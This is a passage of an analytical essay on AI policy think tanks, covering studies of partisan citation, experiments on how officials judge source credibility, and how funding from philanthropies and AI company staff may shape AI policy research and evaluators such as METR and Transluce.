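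The way a think tank organizes its work is a limited guide to its partisanship or the reliability of its information. Fagan says AEI is still run much like a university, and McGann classes it as a university without students, but Fagan considers it partisan. Fagan also says Heritage and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities are similar in form, but he respects much of the Center's information and has less respect for Heritage's.

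### Who cites whom

Two recent studies use citations to measure how far policy research has split. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026), a draft working paper, analysed about 2 million documents published between 1998 and 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organizations. It recorded which documents cite each other and which cite at least one scientific publication.

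When government organizations cite documents that use science, those documents come most often from think tanks, especially in Congress. The documents they cite that contain no science come mostly from other government organizations. Congressional committees cite left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats control the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans do, and this pattern is clearest in the House.

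Think tanks mostly cite their own side. Left-leaning think tanks cite each other about ten times as often as they cite right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cite each other more than twice as often as they cite left-leaning ones. The data include 72 left-leaning think tanks and 49 right-leaning ones, but that difference alone would give the left a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1. The divide has grown over the past two decades, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cite their own side.

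Kim and colleagues also find that the think tanks that use science most often tend to get more citations from other think tanks, whatever their politics. When both the citing and the cited document use science, they are less likely to come from the same political camp. This doesn't mean that the left and the right are reading each other, because both cite more work from non-ideological organizations such as RAND.

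These findings are correlational. Citing research may help a think tank reach readers outside its own camp, but analysts may also cite more research on topics that were already less divisive. The measure is also rough, since a document counts as using science if it has at least one scientific reference, and the authors didn't check whether think tanks described the research fairly.

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, measured how often both sides cite the same scientific paper. Of the papers cited at least twice in congressional committee documents or publications by ideological think tanks, only 6.7% were cited by both sides. They estimated that this share would be 14.1% if politics made no difference, by shuffling the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations the same.

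Computer science had an especially low rate, at 20–25% of what was expected, while economics reached about half. Papers cited by both sides also tended to be older and more influential in their field, and fewer were preprints, which researchers post before peer review. This is a problem for AI policy analysts, because much of their evidence is a few months old and exists only as a preprint or a company's own report. But the congressional documents end with the Congress that ended in January 2021, before ChatGPT, so the computer science figure is weak evidence of how the parties use research on frontier AI.

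Furnas and Wang found that think tank documents using papers cited by both sides received 36.9% more policy citations than those using only one side's papers, after allowing for differences such as topic, year and think tank. This is another correlation, but it does not support the idea that analysts must cite only their own side's research to get noticed.

### Where AI policy organizations fit

Of the organizations that work on AI policy, RAND is the easiest to classify, since Weaver and McGann use it as a standard example of a contract researcher. CSET, which is part of a university, is closest to the "university without students" category. If the analyst worked at CSET, her main difficulty would be getting careful work to the Senate aide while he still needs it.

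METR is harder to classify. It isn't an advocacy tank in Weaver's sense, because those mostly repackage existing research and METR makes its own measurements. It takes no money from frontier AI companies, but it resembles a contract researcher in some ways because it needs their permission to test unreleased models. A company that disliked a finding could refuse access to its next model. USAID had similar power over its researchers because it decided whether to publish their study.

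The Center for AI Safety does both research and campaigning, so readers may wonder whether its campaigns affected its research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is probably closer to the advocacy end, judging by Whittlestone's advice. It is still less of an advocacy group than Heritage, since analysts can share the aim of reducing AI risk but still disagree about licensing.

Weaver's types fit the field poorly in one respect, because they contrast think tanks that hire for academic credentials with those that hire for political commitment, and many AI policy analysts have both. An organization could recruit only people with doctorates, publish careful papers and take no official position, and still employ almost nobody who puts the risk of catastrophe below 5%. It would look like a university without students, but an official might have good reason to read its work as he would an advocacy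 tank's.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The lesson about timing also applies to AI policy. A better memo next month would help the aide about as little as AEI's book helped Weyrich and Feulner. An honest broker can deliver work on time, as Heritage did, without adopting Heritage's politics. Fagan also says that think tanks rarely decide what Congress talks about and mostly try to attach ready-made solutions to whatever comes up. The Hugging Face break-in gave AI policy analysts a chance to do this, and those who had already drafted proposals were best placed to take it.

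Rich's point that advocacy by some groups can make others less credible probably applies even more strongly to AI, where many organizations share board members and funders. An aide who catches one group exaggerating therefore has some reason to doubt the others, including any that never campaigned.

The findings about parties apply less well to AI policy, because it has not divided neatly along party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators often join the winning side once the result is clear, so the vote overstates their agreement, but a similar vote on taxes or health care is hard to imagine. A study of whether AI policy analysts ignore their opponents would have to group the analysts by how likely they think a catastrophe is, because grouping them by party could miss the main division.

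Neutrality may be more valuable to an AI advocacy think tank than it was to Heritage, because the AI group has no party behind it. Heritage could lose the trust of nearly every Democrat and still shape the Reagan administration, which used its plans and hired some of its staff. A group that campaigns for licensing would probably need votes from both parties and can't rely on either to forgive it for seeming one-sided. But officials may be easier to persuade while they have no party line to follow, which is a reason to advocate now. The citation studies can't show which effect is larger.

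The parties may still divide over AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online already describes the evaluators as partisans, and if enough Republicans agree, committees may start to choose AI experts along party lines, as Kim and colleagues found they do with think tanks. An analyst who has openly backed one party's bill would then struggle to get the other party to listen. An analyst who had not taken sides might be able to fill the role that RAND has between left- and right-leaning think tanks, although critics who already distrust METR may not accept that analyst as neutral either.

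## How officials judge whether a source is credible

The Senate aide can't check much of the licensing memo himself, so he looks at who wrote it. Researchers call it a source effect when a text seems more or less credible only because its stated author or institution has changed.

The name on a study is a sensible shortcut for someone short of time. If university studies have usually served an aide better than lobby groups' studies, he can learn something useful from the name alone. *National Journal*, a Washington magazine, used to ask congressional staff, federal officials and other insiders where they would look for information. *Washington's Media Maze*, a 2011 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reported that only about 10% mentioned an academic expert if they needed something within two hours. Most chose news sites or a web search. With a couple of days to spare, about 65%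 named think tanks and academic experts.

Analysts now also compete with chatbots. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff for Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), and 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. Roughly the same share said experts do.

Officials who rely on names risk giving them more weight than the research. The simplest way to measure a name's effect is to change it and keep the text the same.

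### Doberstein's experiment in British Columbia

Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, tried this on policy staff in the provincial government. Doberstein (2017), in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, gives the full results, and he summarized them in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*

The staff read excerpts of research by academics, think tanks and advocacy groups. Some were about the minimum wage and others about income splitting, which lets couples reduce their tax by dividing their income between them. Half of the staff saw the real authors' names. For the other half, Doberstein switched the names at random and kept the text the same. Everyone rated each excerpt on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". He didn't tell them he was testing whether the names affected their ratings, because officials who are asked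 directly will probably say they judge research on its merits.

One excerpt came from a study of British Columbia's minimum wage by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Under the institute's name, it got the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage excerpts. When Doberstein attributed it to University of Toronto academics, its odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. Staff had rated a paper by real University of Toronto economists very highly, but when he attributed it to the left-leaning Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68%. Overall, officials found academics most credible, then think tanks, then advocacy groups such as the Canadian Labour Congress.

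These percentages are easy to misread because they measure changes in odds, not in the share of officials. If 50 out of 100 officials find a text credible, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. If 80 do, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. A 300% increase multiplies the odds by 4, and a 68% decrease multiplies them by 0.32. The resulting change in the number of officials depends on the starting point, as these made-up examples show.

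| Share who find the text credible at first | After a 300% increase in the odds | After a 68% decrease in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 24% |
| 80% | 94% | 56% |

The Fraser Institute result multiplies the odds by about four, which doesn't mean that four times as many officials believed the excerpt. The other result divides the odds by about three, so the two are closer in size than they look.

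We also can't tell from an odds ratio whether the officials were wrong. Officials reading an excerpt can't see what its author left out, so they have a reason to rate the same words differently if they suspect the Fraser Institute of leaving out more than a university would. Doberstein thinks the officials were prudent to consider the source but may have given it too much weight. He adds that academics may be getting "a free pass", since they also have biases and sometimes leave inconvenient results unpublished.

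Switching from the Fraser Institute to the University of Toronto changes two things at once, because it replaces a think tank with a university and a known ideology with none. This matters for AI policy, where many think tanks have no obvious party. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), which reports a replication in Ontario, Saskatchewan and Newfoundland, gives some help. It confirms the advantage of academics in a larger sample and finds that officials consider sources much less credible when they see them as ideological. Across all four provinces, 701 policy analysts took part, according to Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*

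### Officials in China and Peru

Chinese officials may value a source's closeness to the government, unlike Canadian officials, who seem to value distance from politics. In an online experiment published in 2024, 405 mid-career Chinese administrators judged policy reports labelled as the work of governmental, quasi-governmental or private think tanks. They trusted the governmental think tanks most, and the preference was stronger among women, officials over 30 and those in social service departments. One explanation is that think tanks close to the state know what the agencies are trying to do, while private think tanks depend on outside money. Some administrators may also have hesitated to give the government's own work low ratings.

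Some source effects are harder to defend. Hawkins, in *International Diffusion of Development Knowledge*, describes a trial in which more than 2,000 Peruvian officials received messages about a website summarizing over 400 studies. The officials were much more interested when the messenger was an American student than when the messenger was Peruvian. The website was the same, and a student's nationality is weak evidence of the quality of other people's studies. The messenger's gender made no difference, nor did telling officials that others were interested.

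### What people in Washington say they trust

Surveys of congressional staff suggest they most want accurate information from impartial people. *Credibility on Capitol Hill* (GW Today, 2012) describes a George Washington University survey of nearly 3,000 staffers and lobbyists. Among the staffers, 45% said credible, reliable information was the most important factor in getting access to a member of Congress, and 28% named an existing relationship. Only 2% chose a powerful reputation as a lobbyist or support from a political action committee, though few staffers would want to say in a survey that donations buy meetings.

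Staffers most valued the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions for members of Congress. Fifty-five percent named it, 39% named academic or issue experts, and 32% named the Congressional Budget Office. "Issue experts" could include think tank analysts and even some campaigners, so these results don't show whether staffers make the same distinction as Doberstein's officials.

Staffers also say they don't get enough neutral advice. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, 81% of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. This unmet demand helps an honest broker, as long as both parties see her as one.

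In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) surveyed about 3,500 people they call political elites, including congressional staffers, civil servants, lobbyists, political journalists, judges and executives. The researchers asked how much these people trusted scientists to produce knowledge that is "unbiased and accurate".

| | Democratic elites | Republican elites |
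|---|---|---|
| **Trust scientists completely or partially** | 96.0% | 63.7% |
| **Trust scientists completely** | 44.1% | 9.9% |
| **Rate the National Academies "very trustworthy" on public policy** | 61.2% | 22.8% |

A little over half of each party's elites trust scientists partially (the first row minus the second). Most of the remaining Democrats trust scientists completely, while most of the remaining Republicans don't trust them even partially. Fewer than a quarter of Republican elites gave the top rating to the National Academies, which were set up to give the government independent scientific advice.

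A university affiliation may therefore help an analyst less in a Republican office than in a Democratic one. But the survey asked about scientists, and an aide may not consider someone who compares licensing with liability to be a scientist. Elites in both parties also had more trust in scientists than their party's likely voters did, so studies of the public are an imperfect guide to officials.

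### When a scientist takes a position

Most experiments on advocacy and credibility have used members of the public and climate scientists. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* surveyed 71,922 people and found that majorities in most of those countries wanted scientists to be more involved in policy. But people may react differently when a scientist actually makes a demand.

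John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues tested this in 2014 and published the results in 2017. A member of the team described the experiment in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, published in The Conversation. Participants read a short biography of Dr. Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of his Facebook posts promoting an interview. In some versions of the post, he discussed new evidence or the risks and benefits of several policies. In others, he called for action in general, for limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants, or for more nuclear plants.

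The climate scientist's credibility fell noticeably only when he argued for nuclear power. People found him about as credible when he campaigned against coal emissions as when he set out a range of policies, which is close to what Pielke wants from an honest broker. His advocacy did not noticeably reduce trust in other climate scientists either.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of credibility. It tested six levels of advocacy (Eos, *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*) on 1,235 Americans (The Scientist, *The Science of Science Advocacy*), or about 206 people per group if the groups were equal. Comparing two groups of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). Donner, the climate scientist who had challenged Pielke on Twitter,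 welcomed the study but warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that it was not "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

Scientists do seem to lose some credibility when they behave more confrontationally. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes advocacy, such as recommending a policy through normal channels, from activism, such as protesting. In the first study, 491 Americans compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. They rated the activist as less competent, at 5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations), but agreed with the two scientists' comments about equally.

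In the second study, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested while blocking a railway, and the other scientist only taught and did research. Participants rated the activist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations lower than the other scientist's, and the credibility of the activist's findings 0.54 lower. Trust in other scientists in the field fell by 0.25. Thürmer and colleagues call the negative effects of activism "small but reliable", which seems to understate the effect of the arrest. Each participant saw both scientists, which probably made the contrast more obvious than in ordinary life.

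An AI policy analyst who recommends licensing in a memo is closer to Kotcher's Dr. Wilson than to the scientist on the railway. If she also organizes rallies outside AI companies, the scientist on the railway becomes a more relevant comparison. The activist in the first study also reported seeing no strong divide between research and activism, which may have lowered the competence rating more than the rallies did.

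### *Nature* and the 2020 election

Experts can lose much more trust by taking sides in an election. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how people reacted to learning this. He recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 and analysed responses from the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

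Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced belief that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and belief that it was unbiased by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, these beliefs rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. There was little evidence that the endorsement changed opinions of the candidates.

Zhang also tested behaviour by offering participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news sites on how well vaccines worked against new Covid-19 variants. Among Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for the *Nature* article. Reading about the endorsement cut that share by 14.2 percentage points, or 38%, which means some supporters turned down health information because of a political opinion published elsewhere in the journal.

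Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed Zhang's data without running a new experiment. They confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists in general fell. Zhang warns that his experiment can't show how long the effects last, or how much damage the endorsement did in real life, where many people never heard about it.

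### Why the results differ

Zhang suggests that the findings differ from those of Kotcher's study because supporting a policy is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. Participants in Kotcher's study rated all of Dr. Wilson's posts as more scientific than political, whereas an endorsement is clearly political.

Kotcher's main result also covers all participants, whereas Zhang separated Trump supporters from Biden supporters. Averaged over both groups, the loss of trust in *Nature*'s knowledge is about 0.27 standard deviations, which an experiment the size of Kotcher's could easily have missed. A small average loss can therefore hide a large one among the people who disagree. However, Kotcher's team did look at conservatives and found that they rated Dr. Wilson lower whether or not he advocated anything.

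The topic matters because people judge a source partly by whether it tells them something they find plausible. Zhang cites economic models of this, and the licensing memo shows how they work. Suppose the aide thinks there is a probability c that the analyst is a campaigner who would recommend licensing whatever the evidence, and a probability f that a fair-minded analyst would recommend it. After he reads her recommendation, the probability that she is a campaigner becomes

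c / (c + (1 − c) × f).

If he starts with c at 20% and thinks a fair-minded analyst would recommend licensing half the time, his suspicion rises to 33%. If he thinks licensing is such a bad idea that a fair-minded analyst would recommend it only one time in ten, it rises to 71%. If he thinks any fair-minded analyst would recommend it, it stays at 20%. This fits the experiments fairly well. It was probably harder to persuade people to support nuclear power than cuts in coal emissions, and Biden supporters had little reason to think worse of *Nature* for agreeing with them.

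The same reasoning explains why a recommendation lowers trust more when it comes as a surprise. If the aide already knows that the analyst campaigns for licensing, he learns nothing new about her from her recommendation. Before the experiment, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it "not likely at all" lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. But even those who were sure lost some, so an analyst who makes her position well known would still lose some trust.

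### How far this applies to AI staff in Washington

None of these experiments tested congressional aides, and none was about AI. Source effects probably exist in Congress too, since they have appeared among officials in three very different countries and aides have little time to check what they read. The size of these effects in Congress is much less certain. Officials in British Columbia knew what to expect from the Fraser Institute on the minimum wage, but an aide may never have heard of METR or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. That aide may learn little from the name and may rely instead on who recommended the analyst.

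Congressional aides also have different jobs from the officials Doberstein studied, who were public servants expected to work for whichever party governs. An aide works for a politician and may welcome a think tank that shares the politician's views, while a public servant would discount it. The partisan citation patterns in Congress are consistent with this. An open advocate could therefore gain trust in some offices and lose it in others.

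Officials who know less about AI probably give more weight to a source's name. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that there is "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". Republican offices may therefore depend more on outside experts while trusting scientists less.

An aide can also get to know an analyst over months, whereas participants in these experiments judged strangers from a short text. The two staff directors Smith questioned trusted their favourite lobbyists because they had dealt with them for years. Good work over a long period might make up for an analyst's known position on licensing, but none of the experiments lasted long enough to test that.

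No one seems to have published a survey of which AI experts officials trust, or of whether they trust an analyst less if she expects a catastrophe. Recent polls of congressional aides cover their policy preferences instead. In one by Capitol Pulse, 86% of aides, and 77% of those in Republican offices, said government rather than private industry should lead in regulating AI (HillFaith, *HILL STAFF VIEWS*). In another Capitol Pulse result, 57% favoured a combination of federal and state rules (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026). On these figures, an analyst who calls for some regulation of AI is unlikely to shock many aides. Licensing is a much stronger demand, and the polls don't show how aides would react to it.

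Doberstein's method could help answer this. A researcher could give aides the same licensing memo under the name of RAND, METR or the Center for AI Safety, and tell half of them that its author campaigns for licensing. If that half also doubted the memo's cost estimates for audits and incident reporting more than the other half did, that would be direct evidence that campaigning for one option damages trust in the rest of an analyst's work.

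## Who pays for AI policy research

AI policy research depends heavily on philanthropists, many of whom worry about catastrophic risk. Governments and AI companies also pay for some of it. An aide who knows an analyst's employer may not know who funds that employer. Funders can affect what officials read without dictating conclusions. Critics of this funding often look for a funder who dictated a conclusion, but evidence of that is rare.

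### How money shapes research without orders

Suppose 100 analysts have studied licensing and half of them favour it. A foundation that fears catastrophe funds 40 of the 50 who favour licensing and 10 of the 50 who oppose it. Officials then hear from the 50 funded analysts, 80% of whom recommend licensing. All of these analysts are sincere and none has changed her mind, so officials can't correct for the imbalance by checking whether an analyst believes what she writes.

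Funders also choose which questions get studied. A foundation worried about extinction would rather pay for a study of licensing than for one on how AI affects wages in call centres, and a company might prefer a study of what licensing would cost it. All three studies could be accurate, but Congress would still learn most about the topics that interest the richest funder.

Hiring prolongs the imbalance. A think tank funded to work on catastrophic risk advertises for people who want to do that work, and a few years later those people choose the next recruits.

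Some results are never published. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bak-Coleman and three co-authors that AI companies skew the evidence by publishing their internal research selectively, designing biased studies and choosing whom to collaborate with. A company that runs ten safety tests and publishes only the three most favorable results can skew the evidence even if each published result is correct.

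The fear of losing a grant can also influence research. Suppose the analyst concludes in January that licensing would do more harm than good, and her think tank's main grant is up for renewal in March. Her director might ask for another round of review that he wouldn't have wanted if she had reached the opposite conclusion, and to outsiders the delay would look like ordinary care.

If a foundation's grantees agree with it, the money may have changed their minds, or the foundation may have picked people who already agreed. An aide who consults them gets a skewed sample of opinion either way, but the money has compromised the grantees' judgement only if it changed their minds.

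### Core grants, project grants and dominant funders

Core funding, also called general support, pays for whatever an organization decides to do. Project funding pays for an agreed piece of work. If a foundation gives a think tank $300,000 for a report on how to set up a federal licensing office, the project is based on the premise that there should be one. If the analyst decides after three months that outside audits would work better, she has to either ask the funder to change the project or write the original report anyway. With core funding, she could write about audits instead.

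But a funder deciding whether to renew core funding looks at everything the think tank has done, so anything it publishes could put the funder off.

The number of funders matters too. A think tank that gets 60% of its income from one foundation is more vulnerable to losing a funder than one with ten equal funders, which would lose only a tenth of its income if one left. But having ten funders gives this protection only if they wouldn't all leave for the same reason. Bak-Coleman found that most members of the AI Evaluator Forum draw on the same pool of money, which suggests that some funders might leave together. A dominant funder can also help by keeping an unfashionable subject going for years when nobody else will pay for it, as Open Philanthropy did with catastrophic AI risk.

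Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still the funder that critics mention most. According to Protos, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI, acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says it doesn't let donors control its reporting. Coefficient's archive lists two direct grants to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million.

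Coefficient has also given at least $34.6 million since March 2025 to Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI progress, according to the grants listed on Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The largest was $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, and some of the smaller grants were for particular projects, such as a public tracker of data centres. Epoch AI publishes these amounts without its total income, so an aide can't tell from them what share comes from Coefficient, or how badly Epoch AI would suffer if Coefficient stopped giving.

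### Money from AI companies and their staff

AI evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the industry they test. METR refuses money from AI companies and their staff, and accepts only free use of the companies' models.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the non-profit evaluator to take money from AI companies and their employees, within limits. Transluce got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and hadn't carried out any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. A rule against company money alone would not have covered this 38% of its revenue. Even though the donations were unrestricted, an evaluator that needs them again next year may prefer not to anger Anthropic's staff.

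Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as in larger, established industries. An evaluator that earns fees depends less on a few foundations. But a company that pays for its evaluation may also get to choose the evaluator, and would have reason to avoid a strict one.

Companies also have other financial ties to universities. The research that Birhane and colleagues review describes industry-sponsored doctoral programmes, joint grants, and academics who draw high salaries from technology companies while publishing under their university's name. Technology companies also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where Birhane and colleagues published their own paper. The officials in Doberstein's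 study rated university research most highly, so a company that wants officials to believe a study has good reason to fund it at a university.

### Counting corporate capture

The study by Birhane and colleagues is mainly about corporate capture, in which regulation comes to serve companies at the public's expense. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. Funding research is one of them, along with others such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials. The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

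Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the experts had put together. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between 2023 and 2025, around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team narrowed 24,629 search results to 181 relevant Reuters articles, then sampled the 75 from those.

The team found 249 instances of capture, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common categories were influence on public debate and "elusion of law", the team's term for breaking laws on matters such as copyright and privacy or interpreting them in contentious ways.

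The number 249 is a poor measure of how much capture there is. It counts mechanisms in articles, so two stories about the same meeting could add two instances. The result also depends heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the experts selected and 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The Reuters figures are probably the better guide to ordinary coverage, although reporters may miss lobbying that happens in private.

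Identifying capture also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which helps correct careless mistakes but doesn't show that another team would reach the same answers.

The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation. Companies use that argument for their own benefit, but an analyst with no industry money might also make it if she thought licensing would ruin small developers, and she might be right. The study can't tell these two cases apart, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim to have measured whether any mechanism changed a law. They call their work descriptive and interpretive, though they also want policymakers to treat capture as an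 emergency.

Their lab also has funders, including the MacArthur Foundation and the Luminate Foundation. If a grant can influence a think tank concerned about extinction, it can presumably influence a lab concerned about corporate power, and the funding is no more proof of bias in one case than in the other.

### RAND, Horizon and the 2023 executive order

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network was steering officials' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also said that licensing, one of the policies under discussion, could protect leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

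Nobody disputed the funding or the placements. Horizon denied pursuing a policy agenda, and the reporting didn't show that Open Philanthropy had told any fellow what to recommend. The critics' concern makes sense even without such instructions, because an office that gets a free staff member who knows about AI will probably rely on her, and if she came to the subject through worry about catastrophe, that will affect what she notices.

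Outside money has supported congressional staff since at least the 1970s, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began placing scientists in Congress. In December 2023, Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft had helped pay for some of the association's AI fellows in the Senate. By then, both philanthropists and AI companies were paying people who advised senators on AI.

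That month Politico also reported that RAND staff had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological threats. RAND replied that government officials who were worried about catastrophic risk had asked it for analysis.

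These facts are consistent with Open Philanthropy having bought a section of the order. But officials might have called RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, even without the grants, because he had worked in Biden's White House until 2022 and had been concerned about catastrophic risks for years. The grants probably gave RAND more staff to respond to officials.

Open Philanthropy's $15 million was also at most about 5% of RAND's annual revenue, which was more than $300 million. The Foundation for Freedom Online says that more than half of RAND's funding comes from the federal government and treats this as another reason for suspicion. That funding does give RAND a reason to keep federal agencies happy, but it also means that RAND as a whole could have survived losing Open Philanthropy, even if its AI researchers would have been in trouble.

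### The charge about Anthropic's shares

The dispute of September 2026 was about how a funder had invested its money. In the post that started it, Bass (2026) argued that METR can't judge Anthropic independently because the foundations behind METR grow richer as Anthropic does. He wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," which is wrong if taken literally, since METR takes no money from Anthropic. His argument about the foundations' investments has five steps, some better supported than others.

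| Link | Documented facts | Gap or inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Moskovitz and Tuna gave Anthropic shares to a non-profit** | Forbes reported the transfer, and Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation" | Forbes could only say that the stake was up to 0.8% of Anthropic |
| **The shares are most of Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio** | Its latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets | The filing doesn't list Anthropic by name |
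| **Good Ventures pays for Coefficient's grants** | Good Ventures is Coefficient's founding partner and a separate legal body | Nobody outside knows how much of the grant money depends on the shares |
| **Coefficient pays for METR** | METR doesn't name Coefficient among its funders | METR's list isn't complete, and money could arrive through pooled funds |
| **METR goes easier on Anthropic as a result** | METR says it has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company | Bass infers this from the incentives |

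The first link is well supported. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025. A 0.8% stake would be worth $7.7 billion at the $965 billion valuation Anthropic reached in May 2026. If the tax filing counted the shares at $500 million and nothing else in the portfolio has changed, they would now make up about 45% of the total. Bass says they make up the majority, which could be true under slightly different assumptions.

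Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient. This is accurate, but Coefficient still relies on Good Ventures. Critics also pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient.

Coefficient's link to METR is much weaker. METR's listed funders include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, along with individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It has also received money from the British government's AI Security Institute and has a paid contract with the European AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, which raised about $38 million for METR's joint work with RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its own share at about $17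 million. Some Good Ventures money may reach METR through pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, but METR doesn't say who contributes to those funds or how much it receives from each funder.

METR also has a lot of funding that it could lose or need to replace. It raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Protos doubled this to estimate METR's annual income at $142 million, but such commitments can cover several years, so the actual figure may be much lower.

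A rough estimate suggests that METR would lose very little funding by publishing a report that damaged Anthropic. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Suppose the report cut that value by 1%, or $11 billion. A foundation with 0.8% of the shares would lose $88 million. If it gives away 5% of its assets each year, its grants would fall by $4.4 million a year, spread over all its grantees. METR might not be one of them, and if it were, its part of the cut would be very small.

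A funder could do METR more harm by cutting its grant in retaliation, and with $88 million at stake, it would have reason to be annoyed. But this concern applies to a dominant funder, and nothing METR has published suggests that Good Ventures is one. Tarbell is in a more difficult position because it has depended on Coefficient for most of its income.

Bass's argument would also fit either a reassuring or a frightening METR report. He says METR can't risk damaging Anthropic, but also that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by creating hype and a demand for regulation. Without saying in advance what an honest report would look like, he can't use METR's findings as evidence for either claim.

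The listing may make the tie temporary. Holders of more than 0.5% face limits on selling for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal, and most others for up to 180. After that the foundation could sell its shares and buy more ordinary investments. Other foundations will acquire a small interest in Anthropic without choosing to. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so any endowment that holds their shares, or a fund that tracks the American stock market, already has an indirect interest. A rule barring an evaluator's funders from owning any part of Anthropic would soon exclude almost every foundation. A limit on how much of a funder's wealth can be in one AI company would be more practical.

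The listing will also bring money to Anthropic's staff, who could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Some will donate to AI safety groups. METR would have to decline those donations under its current policy, while Transluce could accept them and report the percentage.

### Ties to Anthropic that don't involve money

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. The personal links are easier to document than the investor links. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

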